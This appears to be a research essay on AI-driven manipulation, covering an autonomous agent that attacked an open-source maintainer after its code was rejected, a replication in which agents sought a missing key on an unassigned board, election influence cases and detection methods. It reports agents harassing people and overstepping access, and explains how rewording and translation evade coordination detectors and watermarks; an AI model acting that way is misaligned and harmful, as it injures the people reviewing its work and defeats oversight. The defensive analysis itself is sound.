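Cases like Shambaugh's could help people who do want to cause harm hide their intent. An operator could give an agent a hostile temperament and an innocent task, then truthfully deny having ordered any attack that followed. When operators direct agents to harass or impersonate people, as in some of the campaigns Anthropic exposed, their instructions can be evidence of intent. A hostile personality file is weaker evidence, because a careless operator might have written the same one.

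Volunteers like Shambaugh are also useful targets for intimidation because they decide what goes into software that millions of people use. He described the attack as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". It was far from a coordinated campaign, since it involved only one agent, which openly presented itself as an AI, but the person behind the agent was hidden.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the resulting problem for victims, who can see what an agent does but have no direct way to connect it to its operator. Shambaugh could read Rathbun's blog and code, but he learned about the operator only when that person chose to write to him, and even then he didn't get a name.

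Investigators may also be unable to tell from the text of an attack whether someone ordered it. They can sometimes test possible causes by recreating the situation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) did this for the first step of a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The test used 70 agents on an isolated network, and 35 of them lacked a key they needed to finish their task. Without being told to, 11 of those 35 asked for the key on a message board that nobody had assigned to them.

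Someone could give agents Rathbun's personality file, reject their code and count how many attack the reviewer. A high rate would make the operator's story more believable, but it wouldn't show whether this operator gave an order. The test would also be hard to set up faithfully because the public doesn't know which model Rathbun was using at the time.

A simpler view of these cases is that the agents are defective products and their owners are responsible for them. We hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite without needing to know what the dog intended. On this view, Rathbun's operator is responsible for the attack even if they never wanted it, because they gave the agent a public blog, told it not to ask before replying and could have switched it off.

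This is mostly right, and it works well when the owner is known. According to Interruptrr's *When AI Escapes*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had been broken into, and within a week OpenAI accepted responsibility, saying that an agent it had been testing was the cause. In a smaller case, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh and published quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had invented. It retracted the article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame.

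But the ownership argument doesn't help a victim who can't find the owner. It is also unclear which product was defective in Rathbun's case, since the model, OpenClaw and the personality file may all have contributed, and different people were responsible for each. Intent also matters. A careless owner may need only a warning, while someone who sets up agents hoping they will attack people is likely to do it again. Calling every such attack a defect would let that person pass as careless.

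*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article, proposes a partial solution. It argues that an AI's autonomy can hide what its user intended or could have foreseen, and suggests that investigators examine what they can observe, such as the system's goals and safeguards. In Rathbun's case, the permission to reply without asking and the lack of any caution about public posts would count against the operator, even without proof that they wished anyone harm. But investigators would need the agent's files and instructions to show this, and they can rarely get those without first finding the operator. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that would make agents traceable to their owners.

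## Has AI-driven manipulation destabilised societies?

The attack on Scott Shambaugh harmed one person. Anyone who says that AI-driven manipulation has destabilised a society has to show a much longer chain of events, in which somebody produces manipulative content, people see it, some believe it, some of the believers act on it, and their actions do lasting damage to an institution such as a court, an electoral commission or a bank.

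There is plenty of evidence that operators use AI to produce manipulative content and that people see it. Experiments show that AI can change beliefs and prompt small actions, at least among paid participants. The evidence that these effects destabilise societies is much thinner, and there is no public case up to late 2026 in which AI was the main cause of destabilisation.

### Why the chain is hard to complete

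Only some of the people who see a fake video believe it, and only some of those change their vote. If a video reaches 10% of a country's voters, 10% of those viewers believe it and 5% of the believers switch their vote, then one voter in 2,000 switches. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by 0.1 percentage points. This could decide an extremely close election, but few others.

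A changed election result would destabilise a society if the losing side, the courts and the officials could no longer settle who had won, but a different winner alone would not.

Manipulation can also affect what people and governments do without persuading them. A depositor who thinks a rumour about a bank is nonsense may still withdraw her savings if she expects other customers to believe it. A government may react to a campaign that persuaded nobody.

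### The pathways in the swarm forecast

Schroeder and colleagues describe several ways in which AI swarms could harm democracy. The table compares five of them with the evidence so far.

| Pathway | What has some support | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Operators run crowds of fake accounts, and committed minorities can tip small experimental groups | A real community that changed its view because of an artificial crowd |
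| Segmented realities, in which each group gets its own false picture | A French agency's fake news sites slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences | Groups that moved further apart as a result |
| Harassment that drives people out of public life | A single agent attacked Shambaugh | A swarm that made its target withdraw |
| Withdrawal from public debate | Many people distrust what they see online | People who left because of AI accounts, in numbers that matter |
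| Doubt about electoral bodies, courts and statistics offices, which makes "emergency" measures acceptable | Politicians have spread such doubts without AI | An emergency measure that followed from doubts spread by AI |

Two of these pathways limit each other, because a false consensus works only if people trust the crowd they see, and they withdraw when they stop trusting it. Both could happen to different people, or one after the other, but a society can't experience both at full strength at once. Schroeder and colleagues also expect some resistance. People may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets, and platforms that earn money from attention have a reason to step in before their users leave.

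### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election comes closest to a case of AI-driven manipulation destabilising a society. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

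The intelligence documents that Romania's president had declassified two days earlier described paid influencers and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote. They didn't show that AI agents ran the accounts, or how many voters the campaign had persuaded. It is also unclear who sponsored the campaign. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

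Cancelling a national election seriously disrupts a country's democratic procedures, so this case did involve destabilisation. But the court caused that disruption itself, acting on what it thought had happened, without an estimate of how many votes the campaign had changed. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts shouldn't annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

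Romania reran the election in May 2025 without Georgescu on the ballot, and the centrist Nicușor Dan won. The losing candidate asked the court to annul that result too, but the court refused and Dan took office. Romania still settled the dispute through its procedures, though they were strained.

### Moldova and Hungary

Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025 is a clearer case of AI use. The former Sputnik Moldova editor whom Anthropic exposed was using Claude against President Maia Sandu, and the BBC reported that a Russian-funded network was paying Moldovans to post propaganda and encouraging them to use ChatGPT. Sandu's party still won about half of the vote and kept its majority. The propaganda failed to remove the government it was attacking, though the party might have won by more without it.

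In Hungary, some of the AI-made material came openly from the governing side. In autumn 2025 Balázs Orbán, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's political director, shared an AI-made video in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts. Unlike the targets of a covert swarm, Hungarians could see who had shared the video and hold him responsible, though some may still have believed it. Magyar's party won the election in April 2026.

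### AI-made advertising in the US midterms

American campaigns used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. By May 2026 it had found 33 such advertisements, which had cost about $20 million to run. By 11 October it had found 220, which had cost more than $137 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total from the journalism institute Poynter.

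These sums mostly measure what campaigns paid to get the advertisements seen. An advertisement counts if AI made any part of it, even a clip of a handshake used in place of stock footage. $187 million is less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for all political advertising in the 2026 cycle.

Only 27% of the 220 AI-generated political ads carried a disclaimer about the AI, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the 220 ads and Democrats for 12%.

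The true share of AI-made advertisements with a label is probably even lower. The Wesleyan Media Project's researchers found these advertisements by searching for disclaimers, following news reports and looking for signs of AI on their own (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Labelled advertisements were therefore easier to find, and the advertisements the researchers missed are mostly unlabelled.

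A missing label matters more in some advertisements than in others, as two from the Texas Senate race between the Democrat James Talarico and the Republican Ken Paxton show. In March a Republican committee ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico read out posts from X that, PolitiFact noted, the real Talarico had written. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a later Paxton advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue about God and gender. A label on the first advertisement would tell viewers how the committee made it. A label might not undo the impression left by the second, which attributes to Talarico things he never said.

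Talarico won in an election where Republicans suffered heavy losses. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes him as one of its most deepfaked candidates. The results can't show that the advertisements failed to sway anyone, because Republicans lost for many reasons and might have lost by more, or by less, if they had used ordinary footage.

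Other evidence is mixed. In May The Express Tribune (2026) reported that political strategists and experts thought the advertisements appeared effective, though strategists have an interest in selling them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites growing evidence that they can backfire on the candidate they are meant to help. In a poll described by Greenwood, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Voters can disapprove of such a video and still remember the accusation, so the poll doesn't settle whether the advertisements work.

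### The fake Talarico witness

A covert campaign also targeted Talarico. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused him of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) reports that it drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Independent researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that specialises in fake whistleblowers. The group had spread a similar accusation about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

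The next morning, according to NewsGuard, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. Reliable outlets had not yet published a rebuttal, so this was another data void. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The chatbots may well have made the claim more believable, since people who ask a chatbot whether a rumour is true are trying to check it. The Council's argument about audience size has much less support, because nobody knows how many voters asked the chatbots about the claim.

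It was also somewhat unclear how much foreign activity there was to find. In mid-October, five days before the Talarico video appeared, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that people familiar with US intelligence saw Russia as the most aggressive of the three countries online. Officials feared that all three would use their newest AI methods on the midterms, but it wasn't clear that they had begun.

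### False footage in war and rumours about banks

People have less time to check claims during a crisis. When Israel and Iran fought in June 2025, BBC Verify reported that the three most-viewed fake videos it had found had more than 100 million views combined. AI-made footage spread again in the 2026 war involving Iran.

Those views show only that the footage reached people. Most viewers were probably far from the fighting, and someone in Manchester who wrongly believes that a tower in Tel Aviv is burning can do little damage to either country's institutions. Fake footage is more dangerous when it misleads a family choosing a road out of a city, or an officer deciding whether an attack has begun. Such harm is plausible but would hardly show up in view counts, and nobody has shown that a fake video changed the course of either war.

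Reactions in financial markets are easier to measure. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped by about 0.3%. They recovered within minutes, once officials had denied the story. Some people who saw the picture, or their trading software, acted on it, but the effects went no further because a trusted source could quickly disprove the claim.

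A bank run could do more lasting damage. In a study published in February 2025, the British group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used AI to create false stories that customers' money wasn't safe, then showed them to 500 customers of British banks. About a third said they were then extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said somewhat likely. The two organisations also estimated that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million of deposits.

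The two organisations that ran the study both work on countering disinformation, so they have a professional interest in the threat looking serious. That doesn't make the answers false, but a survey can't show what people would actually do. Ticking "extremely likely" takes no effort. Before moving any money, a real customer would have to open an account elsewhere, and might hear from the bank, the news or a relative, or remember that the government guarantees most ordinary deposits. The £1 million figure assumes that stated intentions predict actual transfers.

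Still, banks are unusually exposed to this kind of attack because fear of a run can cause one. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The bank had real losses, and online talk spread the alarm. An AI-generated rumour would probably work best against a bank that already looks weak, which would make it hard for investigators to tell how much of the run the rumour had caused.

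### The sceptics' case

Before the 2024 elections, many officials and journalists expected AI to do enormous damage. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that six weeks before the presidential vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI-made misinformation, and argues that the alarm rested on very little evidence. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the effects predicted for 2024 had not happened and that older sources of influence had mattered far more.

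They argue that people who want false stories that flatter their side could find more than enough before AI, so a larger supply changes little. They add that attention is limited, most people see little false content, and those who see a lot of it tend to hold strong views already. In their view, party loyalties, economic interests and friends also influence voters, which limits the effect of anything voters see on a screen.

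The sceptics also point out that AI accounted for only a small share of the false content in 2024. Meta said after that year's major elections that AI-generated material was less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated on elections, politics and social issues. People trying to deceive voters mostly used old photographs, misleading captions and ordinary lies, which take little effort and work well enough.

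The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results of European elections in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The article also describes one of the most direct attempts to affect voting that year, in which up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a call from an AI imitation of President Biden that discouraged them from voting. The call was aimed at people's behaviour rather than their opinions, but nobody has shown how many stayed at home because of it.

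This is a strong case about 2024, but parts of it are out of date. Meta's figure is a share of the items that fact-checkers rated, not a share of views, and fact-checkers can miss AI-made text. American campaigns' spending on AI-made advertisements has also risen from almost nothing to $187 million. The argument about demand applies better to articles and videos than to an agent that befriends someone. A lonely person who doesn't want propaganda may still welcome the company, and the agent can introduce politics later.

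DiResta (October 2026) is more cautious than Simon and Altay because she leaves open whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion. She notes that the Iranian propagandists who used Claude for their campaign doctrine also used it to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A better manual helps the office that writes it, but the office's campaigns may still not influence anyone outside it.

DiResta's caution seems right. Simon and Altay show that the disaster many people predicted didn't happen, but she is asking about operations that have improved since. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers held just before the midterms, and it still describes basic questions about the technology's effectiveness as open. Without good measurements, people should be less sure that AI is either harmless or dangerous.

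### Changing the conversation without changing minds

Critics of the sceptical view reply that studies of votes and opinions may measure the wrong effect. The best recent evidence for this comes from a study of Storm-1516 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Two of its researchers, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, explained the study in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026).

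The researchers followed 11 invented stories about luxuries bought by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. The group behind them put each story online and paid influencers to spread it among people who were likely to believe it, until ordinary users were repeating it without knowing where it came from. Most of the stories contained a word that people had rarely used in connection with Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers could therefore measure the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the new word, and compare the weeks before and after the story appeared.

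Each story about a purchase that never took place accounted for, on average, about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after its release. Linvill argues that taking up this much of the discussion can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may respond to what they think the public believes.

The result shows that an operation can take up a noticeable part of a public conversation, which is more than most of the campaigns in earlier sections achieved. However, the study counts posts that mock the Cartier story, and posts from fake accounts, the same as posts from people who believe it. The 11 stories were also well documented, so they may have done better than the group's other attempts. And the method studied relies on paid influencers, not AI, to reach an audience, though AI may make the fake evidence cheaper to produce.

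Effects could also be too local for a national survey to detect. An operation that sways 500 people could decide a council election or split a patients' group. A large effect is more likely in the Central African Republic, where the radio station in Bangui broadcast AI-assisted scripts every day and there are few other sources of news, than in the United States, where most of the research takes place.

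The effects could also be slow. A study that follows voters for eight months, as the best study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign did, can't detect a loss of trust that takes ten years. This is a reasonable warning, but it can also become an excuse for a lack of evidence, since anyone can say that the damage will appear later. The warning is useful only if somebody predicts in advance what should change, in which group and by when.

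### When real evidence looks fake

AI can also reduce trust in material made without it. If viewers know that anyone can fake a video, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. Researchers call this benefit to the dishonest the "liar's dividend".

The best-known American case of real evidence being dismissed as AI-generated came in August 2024, when Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a crowd at an airport in Michigan. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own photographs (Atlantic Council, 2024). One viral argument was that the side of Harris's plane should have reflected the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. Trump's false claim was an attack on a rival, so it was not a liar's dividend in the strict sense, where someone escapes evidence of their own wrongdoing by calling it fake.

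In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some also read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal in text, but made little difference when they had watched it on video.

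So the liar's dividend exists, at least in surveys, but it did not extend to video in data collected between 2020 and 2022. Realistic AI video has since become common, which could make it easier to dismiss real footage as fake. Repeating the experiment now would be one of the cheapest ways to find out whether AI has damaged the trust in video that courts and newspapers depend on.

General distrust is harder to attribute to AI. In a study published in 2020, Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake was more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. The polling company Gallup found that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 2025, the lowest figure it had recorded. But the figure was already down to 32% in 2016, six years before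 ChatGPT. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford University says that Americans were already losing faith in institutions and that AI makes this worse, which is more defensible than claiming that AI caused the distrust.

Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, worries that voters will respond to AI-made advertisements by deciding not to believe anything. That would hurt honest candidates most, because they need voters to accept true evidence. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure, since news of a huge hidden campaign can spread as much doubt as the campaign itself. In experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that common measures against misinformation made people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones.

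### What each case supports

The cases differ in where the evidence runs out.

| Case | Shown | Plausible | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 2024 | Paid and coordinated promotion on TikTok, and a court that annulled the vote | The promotion helped Georgescu come first | AI agents changed the result |
| Moldova, 2025 | Propagandists used AI against the governing party | They cost it some votes | They damaged Moldova's ability to hold an election |
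| Hungary, 2026 | A senior governing politician shared an AI-made attack | Some voters believed it | It destabilised the country |
| US midterms, 2026 | Heavy spending on AI-made advertisements, few labels, and chatbots that repeated a Russian lie | Some voters changed their minds or came to trust video less | AI decided who controls Congress or disrupted the vote |
| Wars involving Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Very large audiences for fake footage | Confusion and bad decisions close to the fighting | Fake footage changed the course of a war |
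| British banks, 2025 | Many customers said they would move their money | A rumour speeds up a run on a weak bank | A rumour made with AI has brought down a sound bank |
| The liar's dividend | False denials helped politicians in surveys when the evidence was text | Better AI video extends this to recordings | AI is the main cause of the long fall in trust |

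## Can platforms and AI companies detect these operations?

Most of the influence operations described so far are public knowledge because a platform or an AI company caught them. Both can therefore detect at least some AI-assisted campaigns, but their reports can't show how many they miss. Researchers have checked how well detection works by planting test campaigns in real data and by buying fake accounts to see whether platforms remove them, and they found large gaps.

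*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between detecting fake accounts, suspicious content and whole campaigns. Investigators of influence operations can learn little from a fluent post about who wrote it, so they mostly look for campaigns by examining what groups of accounts have in common.

### Finding accounts that act together

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for doing this:

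1. Investigators choose a trace that accounts leave behind, such as the images they share, the order of their hashtags or the times at which they post.
2. They link accounts that share this trace, and give more weight to the link when the accounts have more in common.
3. They discard the weak links and examine the clusters that remain.

Accounts that share the same twenty obscure photographs are unlikely to be doing so by coincidence, though unrelated accounts may easily share the same popular news photograph. Pacheco and colleagues used this reasoning to find coordinated Twitter accounts in debates about US elections, the Hong Kong protests and the Syrian civil war, and in cryptocurrency manipulation.

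Busy accounts need a correction, because two news channels that cover the same war will publish many similar posts without coordinating. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, used this one:

similarity = matching posts / √(posts by A × posts by B)

Two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 60 matches score 0.06, while two small channels with 100 posts each and 40 matches score 0.4. Without the correction, large news channels ranked above the fake ones that the researchers were trying to find.

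Platforms can also use evidence other than what accounts post. Meta connected a new network to Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, partly because both had hired the same contractor and disguised their links in similar ways. Meta also found about 575,000 accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. Most were dormant, so there was little or no text to analyse.

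### What varied text hides

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested several detectors on real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels, most of them about politics and the wars in the Middle East. They added AI-written campaigns to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign used 5 to 20 fake channels to promote invented stories, and the researchers knew which channels were fake.

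They scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Searching for identical text scored 1 when the fake channels copied and pasted, but between 0.36 and 0.53 when an AI reworded every post. Detectors for shared links and simultaneous posting also worked only when a campaign's channels behaved in those ways.

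A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It turned each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers, even in different languages. It scored 1 on every campaign that promoted its story often, including campaigns that mixed Russian and English. A campaign can easily use AI to reword its posts, but if it changes their meaning too much, it is no longer promoting the same story.

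Campaigns that promoted their story less often were harder to find. The detector scored 0.87 and 0.94 on two of them, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps with detection. In one test, *CSC* (2026) replaced the text of selected bots with text by similar human users and left the accounts' connections and other features unchanged. A text-based detector that had caught every bot now caught only 60% of them. A system that combined text with other evidence was more stable.

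*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) is more pessimistic, and argues that manipulation by AI agents is fundamentally difficult to detect, partly because agents are hard to distinguish from people and can adapt their messages to the context. The argument draws on simulations, and it applies better to a single conversation than to a campaign, because an operator who runs a thousand agents still has to obtain a thousand accounts and direct them towards a common aim. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also cites evidence that autonomous agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns, so those patterns won't necessarily disappear when agents replace human staff.

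### Does behavioural detection still work?

Meta said in August 2026 that these operations can be detected. It had found the networks in its report through their behaviour, technical clues and connections between accounts, and it said such signals are difficult to hide entirely, even with AI. It also warned that defenders would probably lose their advantage eventually.

Meta's evidence comes from the networks it caught, so it doesn't show how many it missed. Outside tests are therefore more informative, even when they cover a different kind of fake activity.

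The largest recent test is *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. In autumn 2025, the researchers spent about €250 on fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers for harmless posts on seven platforms. They identified 30,011 fake accounts behind this activity and later checked what the platforms had removed.

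| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

In the study, platforms removed an average of half of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. But removing an account doesn't always undo what it did. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all of the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. The study gives two different figures for how much engagement remained on TikTok.

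Meta's Facebook and Instagram removed fewer accounts than average. This doesn't directly contradict Meta's claim, because the test used crude commercial bots and Meta's investigators may prioritise political campaigns. But crude bots should be easier to catch than a careful AI-run persona, so the result is a reason to doubt that platforms routinely catch either.

Reports from outsiders helped only a little. Five days after the team reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts the team showed it but left similar activity on the other posts.

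For the same study, Cyabra, which sells detection services, compared older bots with newer ones that use AI. The older bots mostly boosted each other, which produced dense clusters that investigators could spot. The newer ones more often joined real conversations, for instance by commenting under journalists' posts. Cyabra also examined 3,622 profiles that discussed a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and classified 22% of them as fake. Unlike in the Telegram test, nobody knows the true number of fakes, and Cyabra has a commercial interest in finding many.

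### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when fake accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has one million accounts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. It flags:

- 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts
- 19,800 of the 990,000 genuine accounts

About 32% of the 29,300 flagged accounts are fake, so suspending all of them would remove about two genuine accounts for every fake one. To raise the share of fakes to 90%, the detector would have to catch just as many fake accounts while wrongly flagging no more than about one in 940 genuine ones.

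In a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts, about 98% of the accounts flagged by the same detector would be fake. Published accuracy figures can therefore mislead anyone who applies them to a whole platform. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* says that standard tests often make detectors seem more accurate than they are because of how researchers choose the genuine accounts. It recommends including very active real users, who post as often as bots do.

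A platform can make its flags more reliable by running a second detector on the flagged accounts. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would again flag 9,025 of the fake accounts but only 396 of the genuine ones, so about 96% of the accounts flagged twice would be fake. But the mistakes may well be related. For example, a detector that compares wording and one that compares timing could both wrongly flag protesters who post the same slogan during the same march.

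### When real people look coordinated

Some real movements coordinate openly. An organiser may ask thousands of supporters to share a link at noon, and they may copy the suggested wording. The clusters that Pacheco and colleagues found included users of a gun-control app and accounts that supported the Hong Kong protests. The researchers stress that coordination does not prove bad intent or a false identity. To establish either, a platform needs other evidence, such as one person logging in to hundreds of supposedly separate accounts.

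Detectors can also wrongly flag some political groups far more than others. For the hardest campaign in the Telegram test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the meaning-based detector to catch eight of the ten campaign channels. At that setting, it also flagged about 17% of the genuine channels, or roughly 30. It flagged 27% of the genuine channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones. By contrast, a detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

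The groups were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Some of the apparent mistakes may be correct detections, because nobody knows whether any of the real channels were secretly coordinating. But channels that repeat the same news agencies or state media will resemble each other even without coordinating, and a platform that removed them automatically would silence some political communities more than others.

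Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which AI agents played the ordinary channels. The meaning-based detector, which had scored perfectly on a similar campaign in the real data, scored only about 0.6 in the simulation. The simulated channels' ordinary posts were so alike that they already looked coordinated, with typical similarity scores about 40 times higher than in the real data. This is a problem for Schroeder and colleagues' proposal to test detectors against simulated swarms. The same problem may arise on real platforms, where campaigns could become harder to detect as more people use AI to write their posts.

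In the simulation, the wrongly flagged channels often included ones that had picked up a campaign's story. The same could happen to real people whom a campaign has persuaded. Schroeder and colleagues expect some operators to exploit such confusion by falsely accusing their critics of being bots.

*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) suggests judging the strength of the evidence for manipulation separately from the harm the manipulation would do if it were real. Weak evidence of a serious threat to an election could justify close monitoring, but not a public accusation. This approach would limit the damage from false alarms, though a fast-moving campaign might finish before the evidence became strong enough for firmer action.

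### What AI companies and platforms can each see

As the cases from Anthropic showed, an AI company may learn of a campaign while the operators are still planning it, but it can rarely tell who saw the result. A platform can see the accounts, the advertising and the audience, but not the instructions the operators gave the AI.

Platforms and AI companies can each find more by sharing leads. Suppose an AI company notices a user asking for 50 comments that promote a fake news site. It gives the site's address to a platform, which looks for accounts that post the address and then for other accounts that log in from the same devices. These other accounts promote two more fake sites. The platform sends the new addresses to the AI company, which finds other users who are writing articles for those sites.

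Companies already share some of what they find. A tip from OpenAI led Meta to the network behind the fake Burke Institute, Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate, and Meta publishes technical clues about the networks it removes. Sharing leads can also spread mistakes, so a company that receives a lead should look for its own evidence before suspending anyone.

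AI companies can't see how their open-weight models are used when operators run them on their own machines. Antonakaki and Ioannidis wrote their test campaigns with an open-weight model that ran on a single high-end graphics processor. An influence operation could do the same, and the groups The New York Times described reportedly did.

If careful operators move to open-weight models, AI companies' reports will increasingly describe the careless ones. Platforms will still be able to see the posts, but they will have to find more campaigns without a tip from an AI company, and the tests so far suggest that they do this unevenly.

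### Provenance labels and watermarks

Companies can try to mark where content comes from instead of looking for fakes. Some cameras and editing programs do this with Content Credentials, a type of provenance label that records how they made a file. The device or software attaches this record to the file and signs it with a secret key, so anyone can check whether the file or the record has changed since.

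A valid label supports the record attached to a file, but it doesn't verify what people claim about the file. Someone can still post a genuine photograph of a 2019 flood and say the flood happened yesterday. A missing label proves even less, because screenshots don't keep the label and many websites remove it when people upload a file. Labels can also endanger people if they include a name or location. A photographer at a protest needs to be able to leave these out, even though the record is then weaker evidence.

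A watermark is a hidden pattern showing that a particular AI system made something. In a well-known method for text, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. If the lists are the same size, about half the words in ordinary text will be green, so a much higher share suggests a watermark.

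Suppose that 130 of the 200 words in an article are green, when chance alone would give about 100:

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

Ordinary text would contain that many green words less than once in 50,000 times. But a 20-word comment would have the same share, 13 green words, or more by chance about one time in eight. Watermarks therefore work much better on articles than on the short comments that many influence operations post. A platform could test many comments from one account together, but it would need the key or the developer's help.

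Rewriting or translating text can weaken its watermark, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the watermark out. A watermark also doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive, since someone who uses AI to translate her own honest opinion would produce watermarked text too. The watermark needn't identify her, but a developer that gave each customer a different one could trace anonymous writing back to its author.

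### Proving that there is a person behind an account

A personhood credential is meant to show that an account holder is a real person without revealing who they are. In the design Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, an issuer such as a government checks that each person is real and gives them only one credential. When they join a website, their software proves that they hold a valid credential and provides a code that works only there. The website can stop them from opening a second account, but it doesn't learn their name and can't match their code to the ones they use on other websites.

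Requiring a separate credential for each account could make large campaigns much more expensive. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that ordinary fake accounts cost less than a euro each for every platform they tested, and about one cent each for Instagram and X. With the requirement, an operator with 1,000 accounts would also have to buy, borrow or steal credentials from 1,000 people.

But a credential can't show that its holder writes the posts or believes them. The employees of the Internet Research Agency were real people and would have qualified for one. Someone could also lend a credential to an AI agent, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that criminals can take over verified accounts. They suggest periodically rechecking users, which would limit the damage but give honest users more to do.

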